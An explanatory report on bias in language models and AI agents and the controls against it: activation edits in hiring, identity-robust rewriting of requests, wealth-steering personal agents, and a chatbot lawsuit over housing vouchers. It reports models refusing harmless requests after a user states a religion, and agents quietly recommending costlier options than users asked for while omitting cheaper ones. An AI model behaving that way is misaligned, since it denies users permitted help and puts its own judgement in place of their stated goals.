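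The edit also worked where removing names would have failed. In one experiment, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small favoured the Black colleges by about 7.6 points on average. After the edit, the gaps were about 2 points and 1 point in the other direction. The researchers had derived the direction used in the edit from profiles that never mentioned these colleges, so it seems to represent something closer to race itself than to a list of names.

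This method resembles the older edit to word vectors, which mostly hid gender bias, so some suspicion is reasonable. But Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by the model's decisions rather than by the vectors, and they applied it throughout the model, which gives later layers less chance to recover the information. They do not claim to have erased the model's concepts of race and gender. A stereotype could survive in some form that these decisions did not reveal.

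The edit reduced ability negligibly in two models and noticeably in Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points on MMLU. Setting each position to zero instead of the midpoint had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The paper attributes the change in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot be right for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit it accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black ones, and afterwards it accepted about 67% of both. Correcting the bias alone should have produced a common rate between 48% and 59%. The edit also made the model more lenient towards everyone, which would matter to an employer with a limited number of interview slots.

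If the edit runs at every token in a general chatbot, the model may fail to take a user's sex into account when she asks which cancer screening she needs. This problem does not arise in hiring, and Karvonen and Marks did not test such requests. An operator could switch the edit on only for some tasks, but would then need a way to decide which ones.

### Taking identity out of the question

That decision is the core of identity-robust generation, a method that changes the user's request but not the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed it for first-person fairness, where users mention their own identity and then ask about something else (*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, 2026).

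The discrimination that such an instruction addresses can be blatant. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) gives the example of a school maths problem about a man who buys a house, repairs it and sells it. A model calculated a profit, although it got the figure wrong. When the prompt also said that the user was Muslim, the model refused to answer, objecting that the question promoted illegal activity.

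Zhang and colleagues first checked whether a stated identity changes a model's internal representation of what is true or only its written answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time for every stated identity, while the accuracy of the model's written answers differed between identities by up to 3.8 points. The information needed to answer correctly appears to be in the model whoever the user is, so it makes sense to keep the stated identity from affecting how the model uses it.

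Suppose a user writes, "I'm Hindu and I'm 70. How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?" The method works as follows:

1. **Find the identity terms.** A small program trained to recognise such terms marks "Hindu" and "70".
2. **Test whether each one matters.** A language model considers whether removing the term would change the information needed for a correct answer. Religion makes no difference to the dose, but age may. If the model is unsure, its instructions are to keep the term.
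3. **Answer without the irrelevant ones.** The model rewrites the request as "I'm 70. How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?" and answers that.
4. **Restore the tone, if wanted.** The model may adapt the style of the finished answer to the user, but not its content. A further check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

Hoffstedde and colleagues' study offers some support for deleting information instead of telling a model to ignore it. When a filter replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder, the preference for women almost disappeared. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because without names the male and female versions of each request were identical. The more informative finding was that, as a side effect, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute this to a clash with the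 model's safety filter. Such refusals would leave many applicants with no assessment.

### Measuring the spread between users

Zhang and colleagues measured bias by how far the scores for different identities lie from their average:

PB = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − s̄|

PB stands for personalisation bias, *n* is the number of identities, sᵢ is the model's score when the user states identity *i*, and s̄ is the average of those scores. If a model gets 78% of questions right for Muslim users, 80% for Hindu users and 82% for Christian users, the average is 80%. The scores are 2, 0 and 2 points from that average, so the bias is 4/3 = 1.33 points. The name comes from Vijjini and colleagues, but their formula squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 1.63 for the same scores. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

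The tests covered 18 identities, such as "a PhD", "unemployed" and "a senior citizen", and three open models: Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. For comparison, the researchers tried a system prompt that told the model to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". The table shows the bias in points, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark and what it tests | No control | Instruction | Identity-robust generation |
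|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro: difficult general knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AmbigQA: questions with several meanings | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject: refusing dangerous requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Identity-robust generation reduced bias on every benchmark and with every model. The paper reports an average reduction of 77%, though the reductions on the four benchmarks (77%, 89%, 73% and 57%) average 74%. The instruction to ignore identity worked well only on MMLU-Pro, and most of that reduction came from gpt-oss, whose bias fell from 4.48 to 0.61.

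The instruction raised the bias on the safety benchmark by 32%. Most of the rise also came from gpt-oss, which went from 0.83 to 1.41, while Qwen3's bias fell. StrongReject has only 313 requests, so each is worth about 0.32 points. For gpt-oss, the typical identity moved from about 2.6 requests away from the average to about 4.4, and chance may account for some of that. The result is a good reason not to assume that an instruction helps, but it is weak evidence that instructions generally make safety less equal.

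Identity-robust generation also helped with other ways of stating an identity. When the researchers put phrases from real chats in front of the TruthfulQA questions, the method brought accuracy closer to the level without the phrase in all three cases. The plain instruction did slightly better with "I was born in 1985" but made things slightly worse with "I am interning at a company".

### Equal scores can be equally bad

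This measure compares users who state an identity only with one another, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly for every group has a bias of zero, even if it would answer 80% correctly for someone who mentioned no identity. Vijjini and colleagues found such a loss in the model Mixtral, which was less accurate on general knowledge whichever identity the user stated. A control could make such a model look fair by lowering its accuracy for the better-served groups to that of the rest.

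Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared their method with a baseline in which the user states no identity. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 80.3% at baseline and 80.5% when the user stated an identity and the method was applied. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 51.0% and 50.8%, and the scores on the other two benchmarks were as close. The method had equalised the scores by restoring the quality that users lost when they mentioned their identity. The paper reports this comparison for only one of the three models.

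The baseline also makes the benchmarks a weak test of the relevance check, which should distinguish the method from a much cruder program that deletes every mention of identity. The researchers created most of their test requests by putting a sentence such as "I am Hindu" in front of an unrelated question. Deleting that sentence restores the original question, so the cruder program would have scored about as well.

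### Where relevance is hard to judge

Two of the researchers evaluated the relevance check by inspecting 500 rewritten requests. They approved 98.8%, which leaves about six errors. In one, the program treated "woman" as irrelevant to a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans were working longer hours, because the topics were related.

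The requests came from TruthfulQA, where the user's identity seldom affects the answer, so the error rate could be much higher in ordinary use. Suppose a Muslim user asks which vitamin D capsules to buy. Many capsules contain gelatine, which often comes from pigs. A model might warn her about this if the request mentions her religion, but it will not if her religion has been removed as irrelevant. The instruction to keep doubtful terms offers some protection, but only if the model doing the check identifies gelatine as a possible problem.

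If the program keeps an irrelevant term, the user is no worse off than before, but if it deletes a relevant one, she gets a poorer answer and probably never learns why. A chatbot could reduce this risk by telling her which details it removed and offering to use them. The operator of a medical or legal service could also list in advance the characteristics that must stay in the request.

Zhang and colleagues tested the step that restores the tone by adapting answers for users with a high-school education and users with a PhD. The reading level of the answers differed clearly between the groups, while the bias in accuracy stayed low. An ordinary instruction to suit the user's level also changed the style, but it increased the bias on two of three benchmarks. Restoring the tone also carries a risk, because the final check protects only the meaning of an answer. Someone who mentions leaving school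 at 16 may not want simpler sentences, and a correct answer can still be condescending, a problem found in Claude 3 Opus's answers to users with little schooling.

### When nobody states an identity

A program that deletes stated identities can't remove implied ones, including those that a dialect suggests. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. From these details, the models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender very accurately. When the researchers removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash could hardly identify ethnicity, while identifying gender depended more on hobbies and activities.

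These details also affected the outcome. Across 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese and White men tended to do best, although all candidates for a job had the same qualifications. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, so the effect on a typical applicant is probably smaller. But an operator cannot delete such details as easily as a name, because speaking Malay or running a robotics club may be a real qualification.

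Editing the model's activations is more promising here, as the experiment with colleges showed, but researchers have tried it on few characteristics. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female. To cover another characteristic, a developer would have to think of it first, then get labelled examples and find a separate direction for it. Nobody has reported whether the method would remove the effect of the hobbies and languages in Tan and colleagues' study.

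The business responsible for a chatbot often cannot edit the underlying model, because editing requires access to the model's internal activations. A business that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an API lacks that access, since the API carries only requests and replies. It could ask its supplier for an edited version or switch to an open model that it runs itself. Identity-robust generation doesn't require access to activations, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the large commercial models. It needs extra model calls for each request, which add delay and expense.

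For a business with one narrow service, deleting identity details may be enough. A lettings chatbot rarely needs an applicant's religion to arrange a viewing, so its software can delete any mention of it without using a model to judge its relevance. Where the software holds the user's profile, as with a personal agent, the operator can withhold the attribute before it reaches the prompt. The operator can still add an instruction to ignore identity, provided they test it on realistic requests and do not count it as protection until the gap has closed.

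## Personal agents that steer by wealth: limiting what the agent may see

Withholding a fact from a chatbot is harder when the chatbot can look it up. A personal agent is a chatbot that can search, book and buy for its user, and people can connect one to their email, calendar or financial accounts so that it needs fewer instructions. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (September 2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether this access changes what an agent recommends. They found that many agents picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made an identical request.

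### One request from 32 users

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex so that names could not affect the results. Every Alex was either well or badly placed in each of five respects: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 32 users covered every combination, so sixteen were wealthy, sixteen lived from one pay cheque to the next, and both groups had the same mix of the other four attributes.

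The agents picked from the same three lists for every user: 200 flights from Denver to Chicago at $91 to $883, 200 health insurance plans in Colorado at $85 to $1,350 a month, and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could treat users differently only through what it picked.

Each user made four kinds of request. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. The researchers combined each request with five opening remarks that revealed nothing about money, such as "I need to make a decision soon". The agent could learn about the user in three ways:

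- **Profile.** The prompt contained the whole profile, much as it might contain stored memories.
- **Attribute tool.** The agent could look up each of the five attributes, and the researchers could block any one of them.
- **Inbox.** The agent could open some or all of ten emails, two about each attribute. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 if Alex was rich and wages of $31,400 if Alex was poor.

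Together with blocked attributes and limits on the number of emails, this made 13 levels of access. Combining these with 20 requests, 32 users, three lists and 13 models gave 324,480 trials. A small set of trials in which the agent knew nothing about the user brought the total to about 325,000.

The agent had to submit five recommendations, and the researchers averaged their prices. They then calculated

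gap = average price for the 16 wealthy users − average price for the 16 poor users

If the wealthy users' flights average $400 and the poor users' $250, the gap is $150.

### What the agents recommended

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users on every list for which they gave usable results, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers left out five combinations of model and list, mostly because some Gemini models invented items or prices. With the attribute tool, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. The table shows the flight gap for six models.

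| Model | All attributes available | Finances blocked | Job blocked | Two emails | Full inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 248 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 17 | 197 | 175 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 141 | 10 | 170 | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | −2 | 25 | 13 | 5 |

Nobody told the agents to look up what the user could afford, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 did so in every trial. GPT-5-nano did so in 87% of trials and had a flight gap of only $13, so a model can read financial information without acting on it much.

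The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. That is a fair point, because the researchers gave every agent the same neutral system prompt, and a shopping product may have instructions about price. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

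### Asking for the cheapest flight

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, a gap of $208. GPT-5's gap was $21 and Opus 4.8's was $20. Agents that offered a wealthy user a more expensive flight usually did not mention that a cheaper one existed.

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent that has formed an impression of the user interprets "cheapest" as "cheapest that would suit this person". A specific dollar limit leaves less room for interpretation, and when users set one of $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

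The headline figures average all four kinds of request, so these results also change what those figures mean. Opus 4.8's average gap was $198. If its gap was $20 for the cheapest flight and about zero under a price limit, it must have averaged around $385 for the other two requests. Opus mostly obeyed users who said they wanted to save money, but steered heavily by wealth when users asked for comfort or didn't mention price.

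The gap is based on the average price of five recommendations, so it doesn't measure how much a user would lose. A list can include the $91 flight and still have a high average. A user who reads the whole list can pick that flight, but one who lets the agent book its top recommendation might pay several times as much.

### Blocking financial data

Blocking the financial attribute almost eliminated the gap. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Opus 4.8, flight gaps of $92 to $198 fell to between −$1 and $17. Blocking the user's job usually widened the gap. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, and the flight gap rose in 12 of the 13 models.

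Hiding a user's job from the agent can widen the gap, even though a job is a proxy for wealth. A simplified agent shows why. Suppose it has two clues, the user's finances and job, and scores each as 1 for well off and 0 for badly off. It averages the scores and recommends flights costing $100 plus $200 times the average.

A rich executive scores 1 and a rich shift worker scores 0.5, so rich users average 0.75. A poor executive scores 0.5 and a poor shift worker scores 0, so poor users average 0.25, and the gap is $100. If the operator hides the job, the agent relies entirely on finances. Rich shift workers then rise to 1, poor executives fall to 0, and the gap doubles to $200. GPT-5.5's increase of 40% was smaller, but the same kind of shift could explain it.

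The example also shows a weakness in the test of blocking finances. If the operator hides finances but leaves the job visible, executives get $300 flights and shift workers get $100 flights. Half the rich users and half the poor users are executives, so both groups average $200 and the gap is zero, even though the agent is still steering by apparent wealth. The researchers gave rich and poor users the same mix of jobs, neighbourhoods and other attributes, so blocking finances was almost bound to bring their measured gap close to zero.

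Outside the experiment, rich people tend to have better-paid jobs. Suppose 90% of rich users are executives and 10% of poor users are. The simplified agent's gap is $180 when it sees both job and finances, and still $160 when finances are hidden, because the job now reveals nearly as much. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that hiding single attributes is not enough. Their experiment is good evidence that the agents used financial data, but it probably makes blocking that data look more effective than it would be for real people.

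### Why two emails can reveal more than ten

Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had larger flight gaps when they could read less of the inbox. Opus's gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten, while Gemini's was $175 and $91. Gemini's choice of emails suggests why. When it could open only two, it opened both financial ones in 97% of trials, so its whole impression of the user came from messages about money. With the full inbox, the other eight emails diluted that impression and often contradicted it, for instance by showing that a rich Alex worked shifts.

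The researchers' dilution hypothesis doesn't explain why Opus 4.8's gap was $198 with the attribute tool, which also revealed all five attributes. Perhaps other facts dilute a plain statement that someone has a high net worth less than they dilute a hint in an email. The pattern also varied across models. Qwen3.5-35B had about the same gap with two emails as with ten.

A real inbox might not dilute the signs of a user's wealth. Most of a wealthy person's emails about work, home and holidays would suggest wealth, so each further email could confirm the agent's guess.

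When the models could see only the subject lines, none had a statistically significant flight gap between rich and poor users. But the researchers had used the same subject lines for both groups, so they could not reveal wealth. Real subject lines, such as a private bank's invitation or a final demand for rent, often would.

### Whether tailoring to means serves the user

A human travel agent would also show a rich client and a student different flights, because the client may pay more to avoid a stop while the student needs to hear about affordable flights first. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and they consider it unclear how the gap in what users are shown affects the welfare of those who state no price preference.

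Their data give some grounds for suspicion even then. They compared each group's recommendations with those an agent made when it knew nothing about the user. For flights and insurance, when users expressed no preference, recommendations were 35.9 percentile points higher in price for wealthy users and 2.4 points lower for poor users, a drop within the margin of error. The agents were mainly steering the rich toward more expensive options, though an agent that already suggests cheap options to users it knows nothing about has little room to go lower for the poor.

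Recommending cheaper products can also harm users. Wealthy users tended to get insurance plans with lower deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. Suppose one plan costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible, another costs $400 a month with a $1,000 deductible, and both cover everything above the deductible. Someone who needs $8,000 of treatment in a year would pay $8,800 in premiums and treatment costs under the first plan and $5,800 under the second. An agent that steers a poor, chronically ill user with those needs to the plan with the lower premium would cost her $3,000 that year.

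Steering by wealth could leave users worse off overall even if most of them gained. Xie (2026) cites a field experiment on personalized pricing by the economists Dubé and Misra in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*. They estimated that more than 60% of consumers would pay less than under the seller's best single price, but that consumers' total benefit would fall by 23%, because those who paid more lost more than the others gained. The parallel is loose, because an agent that ranks options does not set prices.

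The case for tailoring is weakest when the more expensive option is no better. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models choose between a cheap flight and a comparable but much more expensive one. The system prompt encouraged them to favour the more expensive flight because its airline was a sponsor. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to disadvantaged users. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it at nearly the same rate to both groups.

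When a user asks for the cheapest flight, there is little doubt about what she wants. An agent that offers her a more expensive one because she can afford it has replaced her goal with its own.

### Guessing wealth from sex and caste

Wealth is seldom a protected characteristic, so an agent that favours or overcharges the rich does not necessarily discriminate in the legal sense. This changes if the agent guesses a user's wealth from a characteristic that is protected.

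*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) provides evidence of such guessing. In this October study, GPT-4o gave 31,734 answers to invented Indian users who asked for financial advice. Their profiles varied in sex, caste, age, education, employment and place but did not state their wealth. GPT-4o had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings, and predict what they would be after the user followed its advice.

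GPT-4o's estimates of total resources were 60.1% higher for men than for women with otherwise identical profiles, and 46.8% higher after the advice. These estimates don't measure money that any woman actually lost. A few very large estimates raise the averages. The median estimate after the advice was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

The predictions alone do not show that women got worse advice. Men's resources were predicted to grow by about 122,000 rupees and women's by about 98,000, but the women started with less, so their predicted growth was proportionally greater (59%, compared with 46%).

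The wording of the advice is more worrying. According to a judging model, men more often heard about investing, property and starting a business, and women about emergency funds, self-help groups and working from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of 200 sampled verdicts. But Mahajan's keyword counts showed little difference in topics. OpenAI had also found that when GPT-4o was told which answer had gone to a woman, it called almost any difference a stereotype, so it matters whether Mahajan's judge was told this too.

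Caste also affected GPT-4o's estimates. India officially recognises Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes as disadvantaged groups, and everyone else falls into the General category. Compared with General users, GPT-4o predicted about 114,000 rupees less for users from Scheduled Castes, 113,000 less for Scheduled Tribes and 73,000 less for Other Backward Classes. Users who did not mention caste got much the same estimates as General users, so leaving it out would have helped the three disadvantaged groups, unless a surname or village revealed it.

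More information might sometimes help instead. When the profiles named the user's district, the gap between men and women after the advice was only 7.9%. Mahajan infers that GPT-4o relies more on sex when it lacks geographic context. But the users in the district profiles all seem to have been 25, while those in the other profiles were 18 to 70, and the gap widened with age. The smaller gap could therefore be due to the district, the users' youth, or both.

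Mahajan's results still point to a risk in blocking financial data. An agent that cannot see a woman's savings may guess them from her sex, and the guess may disadvantage her more than the real figure would. The experiment with 32 users named Alex would not have detected this, because the profiles did not vary sex or race. For a financial service, it may be safer to ask users for a budget than to let the model guess one.

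### Useful options that a profile removes

Users can easily compare prices, but they have no way to notice when a profile also narrows the advice they get. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) tested 13 models with and without a user profile and stored memories. They combined 100 open-ended questions with 50 varied users and pooled the options from all the answers, about 20 per question. They then marked which options would be useful to each user and counted how many of those each answer included.

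GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful options when it had no personal information, but only 34.2% when it had a profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 86.2% to 40.1%. Memories alone lowered the shares less, to 66.4% for GPT-5.4 and 46.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The omissions varied with gender, age and physical health. To measure this, the researchers took the rate at which answers left out a useful option for one group and subtracted the rate for everyone else. For example, if answers about earning more left out "ask for a raise" for 70% of the women and 40% of the men it would have helped, the difference would be 30 percentage points.

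A short list can be as useful as a long one, or more so. For example, someone with a bad knee may prefer four suitable exercises to ten. The measure partly accounts for this by counting only options marked as useful to that particular user, but human reviewers agreed with the marks only about 84% of the time.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried asking the model to first consider whether it needed the profile and memories. This worked well against irrelevant remarks about the user. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Identity-robust generation, which removes irrelevant identity details from a request, might have the same problem, because a user's age or health is often relevant to the advice she wants. A relevance check would keep those details, and the model could still use them to leave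 out too much.

### Limits by purpose

The most direct control is to give an agent only the data that the task requires. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), recommends a US privacy law with this limit. It also recommends that companies use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.

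Limiting what data an agent can access would probably do more to prevent wealth steering than limiting how the data is used. The rule about use is aimed at companies that want the data for advertising, sales or training, whereas an agent that opens a tax email while searching for a flight is still carrying out its instructions, though badly. A limit on access would keep the agent out of that email, because finding a flight doesn't require a tax return. The operator can enforce this limit in software by giving the flight search no tool for reading the inbox, which is more dependable than telling the agent not to look.

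Purpose limits are harder to set for insurance. In the United States, a person's income can determine whether she qualifies for public coverage or a subsidy, so an agent that never sees it may miss the best plan. An operator could have separate software check eligibility and pass on only the result. The agent would then know which plans she could get without having to read her tax return, though her eligibility for a subsidy would still hint at her income.

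Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose a legal duty of loyalty that would require companies running agents in sensitive fields to act in their users' interests. They are mainly concerned with conflicts of interest, such as a hidden commission. The agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested had no commission to earn, so a rule limited to such conflicts would not cover those agents' behaviour.

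### Profiles that users can see and edit

*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to inspect and correct the profile an assistant keeps of them, and to decide which parts it may use for which purposes. The profile would separate what the user has stated from what the system has inferred. It could also include temporary wishes, such as a preference for cheap travel this month. A user who found "high net worth, prefers comfort" among the inferences could delete it or limit its use to planning holidays.

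Their paper is a proposal without test results, and they acknowledge a drawback. A profile clear enough for its owner to read may bring together more about her life than any single company knew before, and anyone else who obtained it could read it just as easily.

Editing also works only on what the system has written down. In the inbox trials, the agent worked out Alex's wealth while it was looking for a flight, and no profile entry recorded the conclusion. Deleting an entry would not have prevented this as long as the agent could still read the emails. Users also cannot rely on writing "I always want the cheapest" in a profile, given how Gemini 2.5 Flash treated that request when users made it directly. An entry with a price limit in dollars would probably work better.

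### Comparing with an answer that ignores the profile

An operator can also run each request twice, once with the user's data and once without, and compare the results. Priyanshu et al. and Wang, Wu et al. used this comparison to measure the effect of personal data, but it could also serve as a safeguard in a working product. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, and the agent suggests one at $336 with access to her emails and one at $128 without. The software can show her the $128 flight, or show both and explain that her emails led to the more expensive suggestion. When a user asks for advice, the software could supplement the personalized answer with useful options that appeared only in the answer produced without the user's data.

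This roughly doubles the cost of each answer, and some of the extra cost is unnecessary. An ordinary program can sort 200 flights by price, so finding the cheapest one does not need a language model's judgement.

The comparison is less helpful when the profile ought to change the answer. Someone with a heart condition should get different advice about exercise, and she would soon ignore the alerts if she got one for every difference. The operator would have to decide which differences to flag. Price is the easiest place to start because the software can compare two numbers without judging whether the advice is good.

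## A leasing chatbot that turned away voucher holders: the duties of operators

The leasing chatbot in *Open Communities v. Harbor Group Management*, a federal case in Illinois, allegedly told renters who mentioned a housing voucher that the landlord did not take vouchers. This is much simpler than steering users by wealth, which requires an agent to read or guess something about their finances.

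The Housing Choice Voucher programme, or Section 8, pays part of the rent for low-income Americans, who can look for a home wherever they like. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a voucher, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing, an apartment complex in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. The AI leasing agent on the management company's website told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a non-profit fair housing group in nearby Evanston.

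### How the investigators found the rule

In February 2023 Open Communities began checking whether the chatbot turned away voucher holders at the company's other properties. The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) reports 99 properties, while Open Communities (2024) reports over 100. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* mentions more than 100 automated refusals.

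Chatbots suit this kind of investigation. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, a law firm's briefing for landlords, points out that testers can repeat the same conversation and compare the transcripts. If a chatbot always sends the same refusal, one conversation per property is nearly enough, whereas finding a modest bias in a chatbot that composes its answers can take hundreds.

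Open Communities and Richardson sued on 25 September 2023. The defendants included Harbor Group Management, its affiliate Harbor Group International, and PERQ Software, the Indianapolis firm that supplied the chatbot. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes "preprogrammed" software that posed as a leasing assistant, detected renters with vouchers and told them vouchers were not accepted. Carey's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) quotes the complaint's main allegation that the companies intentionally used the software to communicate a blanket "no Housing Choice Voucher/No Section 8 Policy".

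### Why refusing vouchers can be race discrimination

The federal Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, but does not mention how a tenant pays. Illinois law bans refusing tenants because they use vouchers, and Disability Rights Advocates' *Housing Rights Initiative v. 160+ Housing Providers* traces that ban to a bill the governor signed in 2022. To challenge the refusals under the federal Act, the plaintiffs had to connect vouchers with race. Open Communities reported that Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, far above their share of the population.

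Suppose 2,000 Black people and 8,000 others ask a landlord's chatbot about flats, and 400 of the Black enquirers and 100 of the others have vouchers. A "no vouchers" rule turns away 20% of the Black enquirers and 1.25% of the others. A Black enquirer is therefore 16 times as likely to be turned away, although the software has no data on anyone's race.

Proving this requires a comparison with everyone who might have rented, because the share of voucher holders who are Black is not proof by itself. If 8,000 of the 10,000 enquirers had been Black, the same rule would have turned away 400 of the 8,000 Black enquirers and 100 of the 2,000 others, or 5% of each group.

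A counterfactual test that changes only the user's name would miss this discrimination. The chatbot would refuse both Lakisha and Emily if they mentioned a voucher, and invite both to a viewing if they didn't. A tester has to vary whether the user mentions a voucher, and then find out who holds vouchers.

Unequal rates are only the first part of a legal claim. Under the test that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put in its rules in 2013, the landlord can answer that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. The tenant can then reply that another policy would serve that purpose with less unequal effects. For example, if the landlord objects that voucher inspections leave flats empty for three weeks, the tenant might suggest booking the inspection before the previous tenant moves out. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, describes a second kind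 of claim, that a neutral policy preserves segregated neighbourhoods. A ban on vouchers in a suburb could also have this effect.

Harbor might have won on the federal claim. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the federal appeals court for Illinois held that because the voucher programme was voluntary, landlords who declined to join it were not liable for the unequal effect on Black renters. Open Communities could argue that a blanket ban across many states was different and that the law had developed since, but no judge ruled on the point. A claim under Illinois's own ban on refusing vouchers does not require statistics about race.

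### What the companies agreed to

The judge signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 23 January 2024. According to the docket entries in Law360's *Harbor Group International*, she dismissed the claims but kept the power to enforce the decree. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* and Open Communities give the main terms:

- Harbor would not deny housing to voucher applicants based solely on their source of income.
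- For two years, it would report voucher applications and denials to Open Communities, in Illinois and seven other states.
- PERQ would not supply any client with a chatbot whose replies unlawfully and automatically denied housing to voucher applicants.
- Open Communities would help both companies write the chatbot's replies about vouchers, review their policies and provide fair housing training.

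The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled to avoid the cost of litigation. The payment, if there was one, is confidential.

PERQ's promise probably has the widest effect, because it covers landlords who were not part of the case. Harbor says it owns and manages 55,000 apartments, but when a vendor changes its product, the chatbot's answers change at every client's buildings.

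The reporting duty is also well designed. Staff could have gone on rejecting voucher holders later even if rewritten replies made the chatbot polite, and figures on applications and denials would reveal that. But those figures went to Open Communities, so outsiders cannot readily tell how many more voucher holders found homes.

The word "solely" leaves a gap. Suppose a flat costs $1,500 a month, and a voucher pays $1,200 of it. If the landlord requires an income of three times the full rent, the tenant must earn $4,500 a month, which hardly any voucher holder does. If the landlord applied the same multiple to the tenant's own share of $300, the tenant would need $900. A chatbot that asks everyone about income and applies the multiple to the full rent will turn away nearly all voucher holders without mentioning vouchers.

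### A setting in the software

The discrimination alleged against Harbor came from a policy that a person chose and the software applied consistently, not from hostile users, skewed training data or a model's associations. Consistency is usually desirable in a chatbot, but here it removed the chance that a leasing agent would ignore the policy or ask a manager for an exception.

Vendors make such policies easy to adopt by offering them as options. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2024) filed a complaint against Tenant Turner, whose software schedules viewings. It alleged that the software refused to book viewings for voucher holders if the landlord did not want them, even where local law forbade this. On one day in the summer of 2022, investigators counted more than 440 listings marked as unavailable to voucher holders. NFHA and its partners also ran more than 50 tests of listings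 between late 2021 and 2023.

A software setting can also be the remedy. The software company Entrata ran call centres for landlords and, according to the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, let clients specify whether they would accept vouchers. Under a settlement with the centre and the city's attorney general, Entrata must set every client's file to accept vouchers wherever the law protects source of income. Entrata and one of the property managers must also undergo 20 compliance tests. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination Lawsuit* describes the changes as nationwide. This control is cheap and dependable because landlords cannot tick a box that tells the software to break the law, but it works only for rules already recognised as unlawful.

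Blanket rules about criminal records raise the same problem, though the law on them is less certain. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) objects that landlords' screening programs regularly reject anyone with a record, regardless of whether they were convicted or how long ago it happened. Black and Latino people are heavily overrepresented in those records. A landlord has a stronger reason to ask about a recent arson conviction than about a voucher, but a rule that treats a dropped charge from 2009 the same as that conviction is hard to justify.

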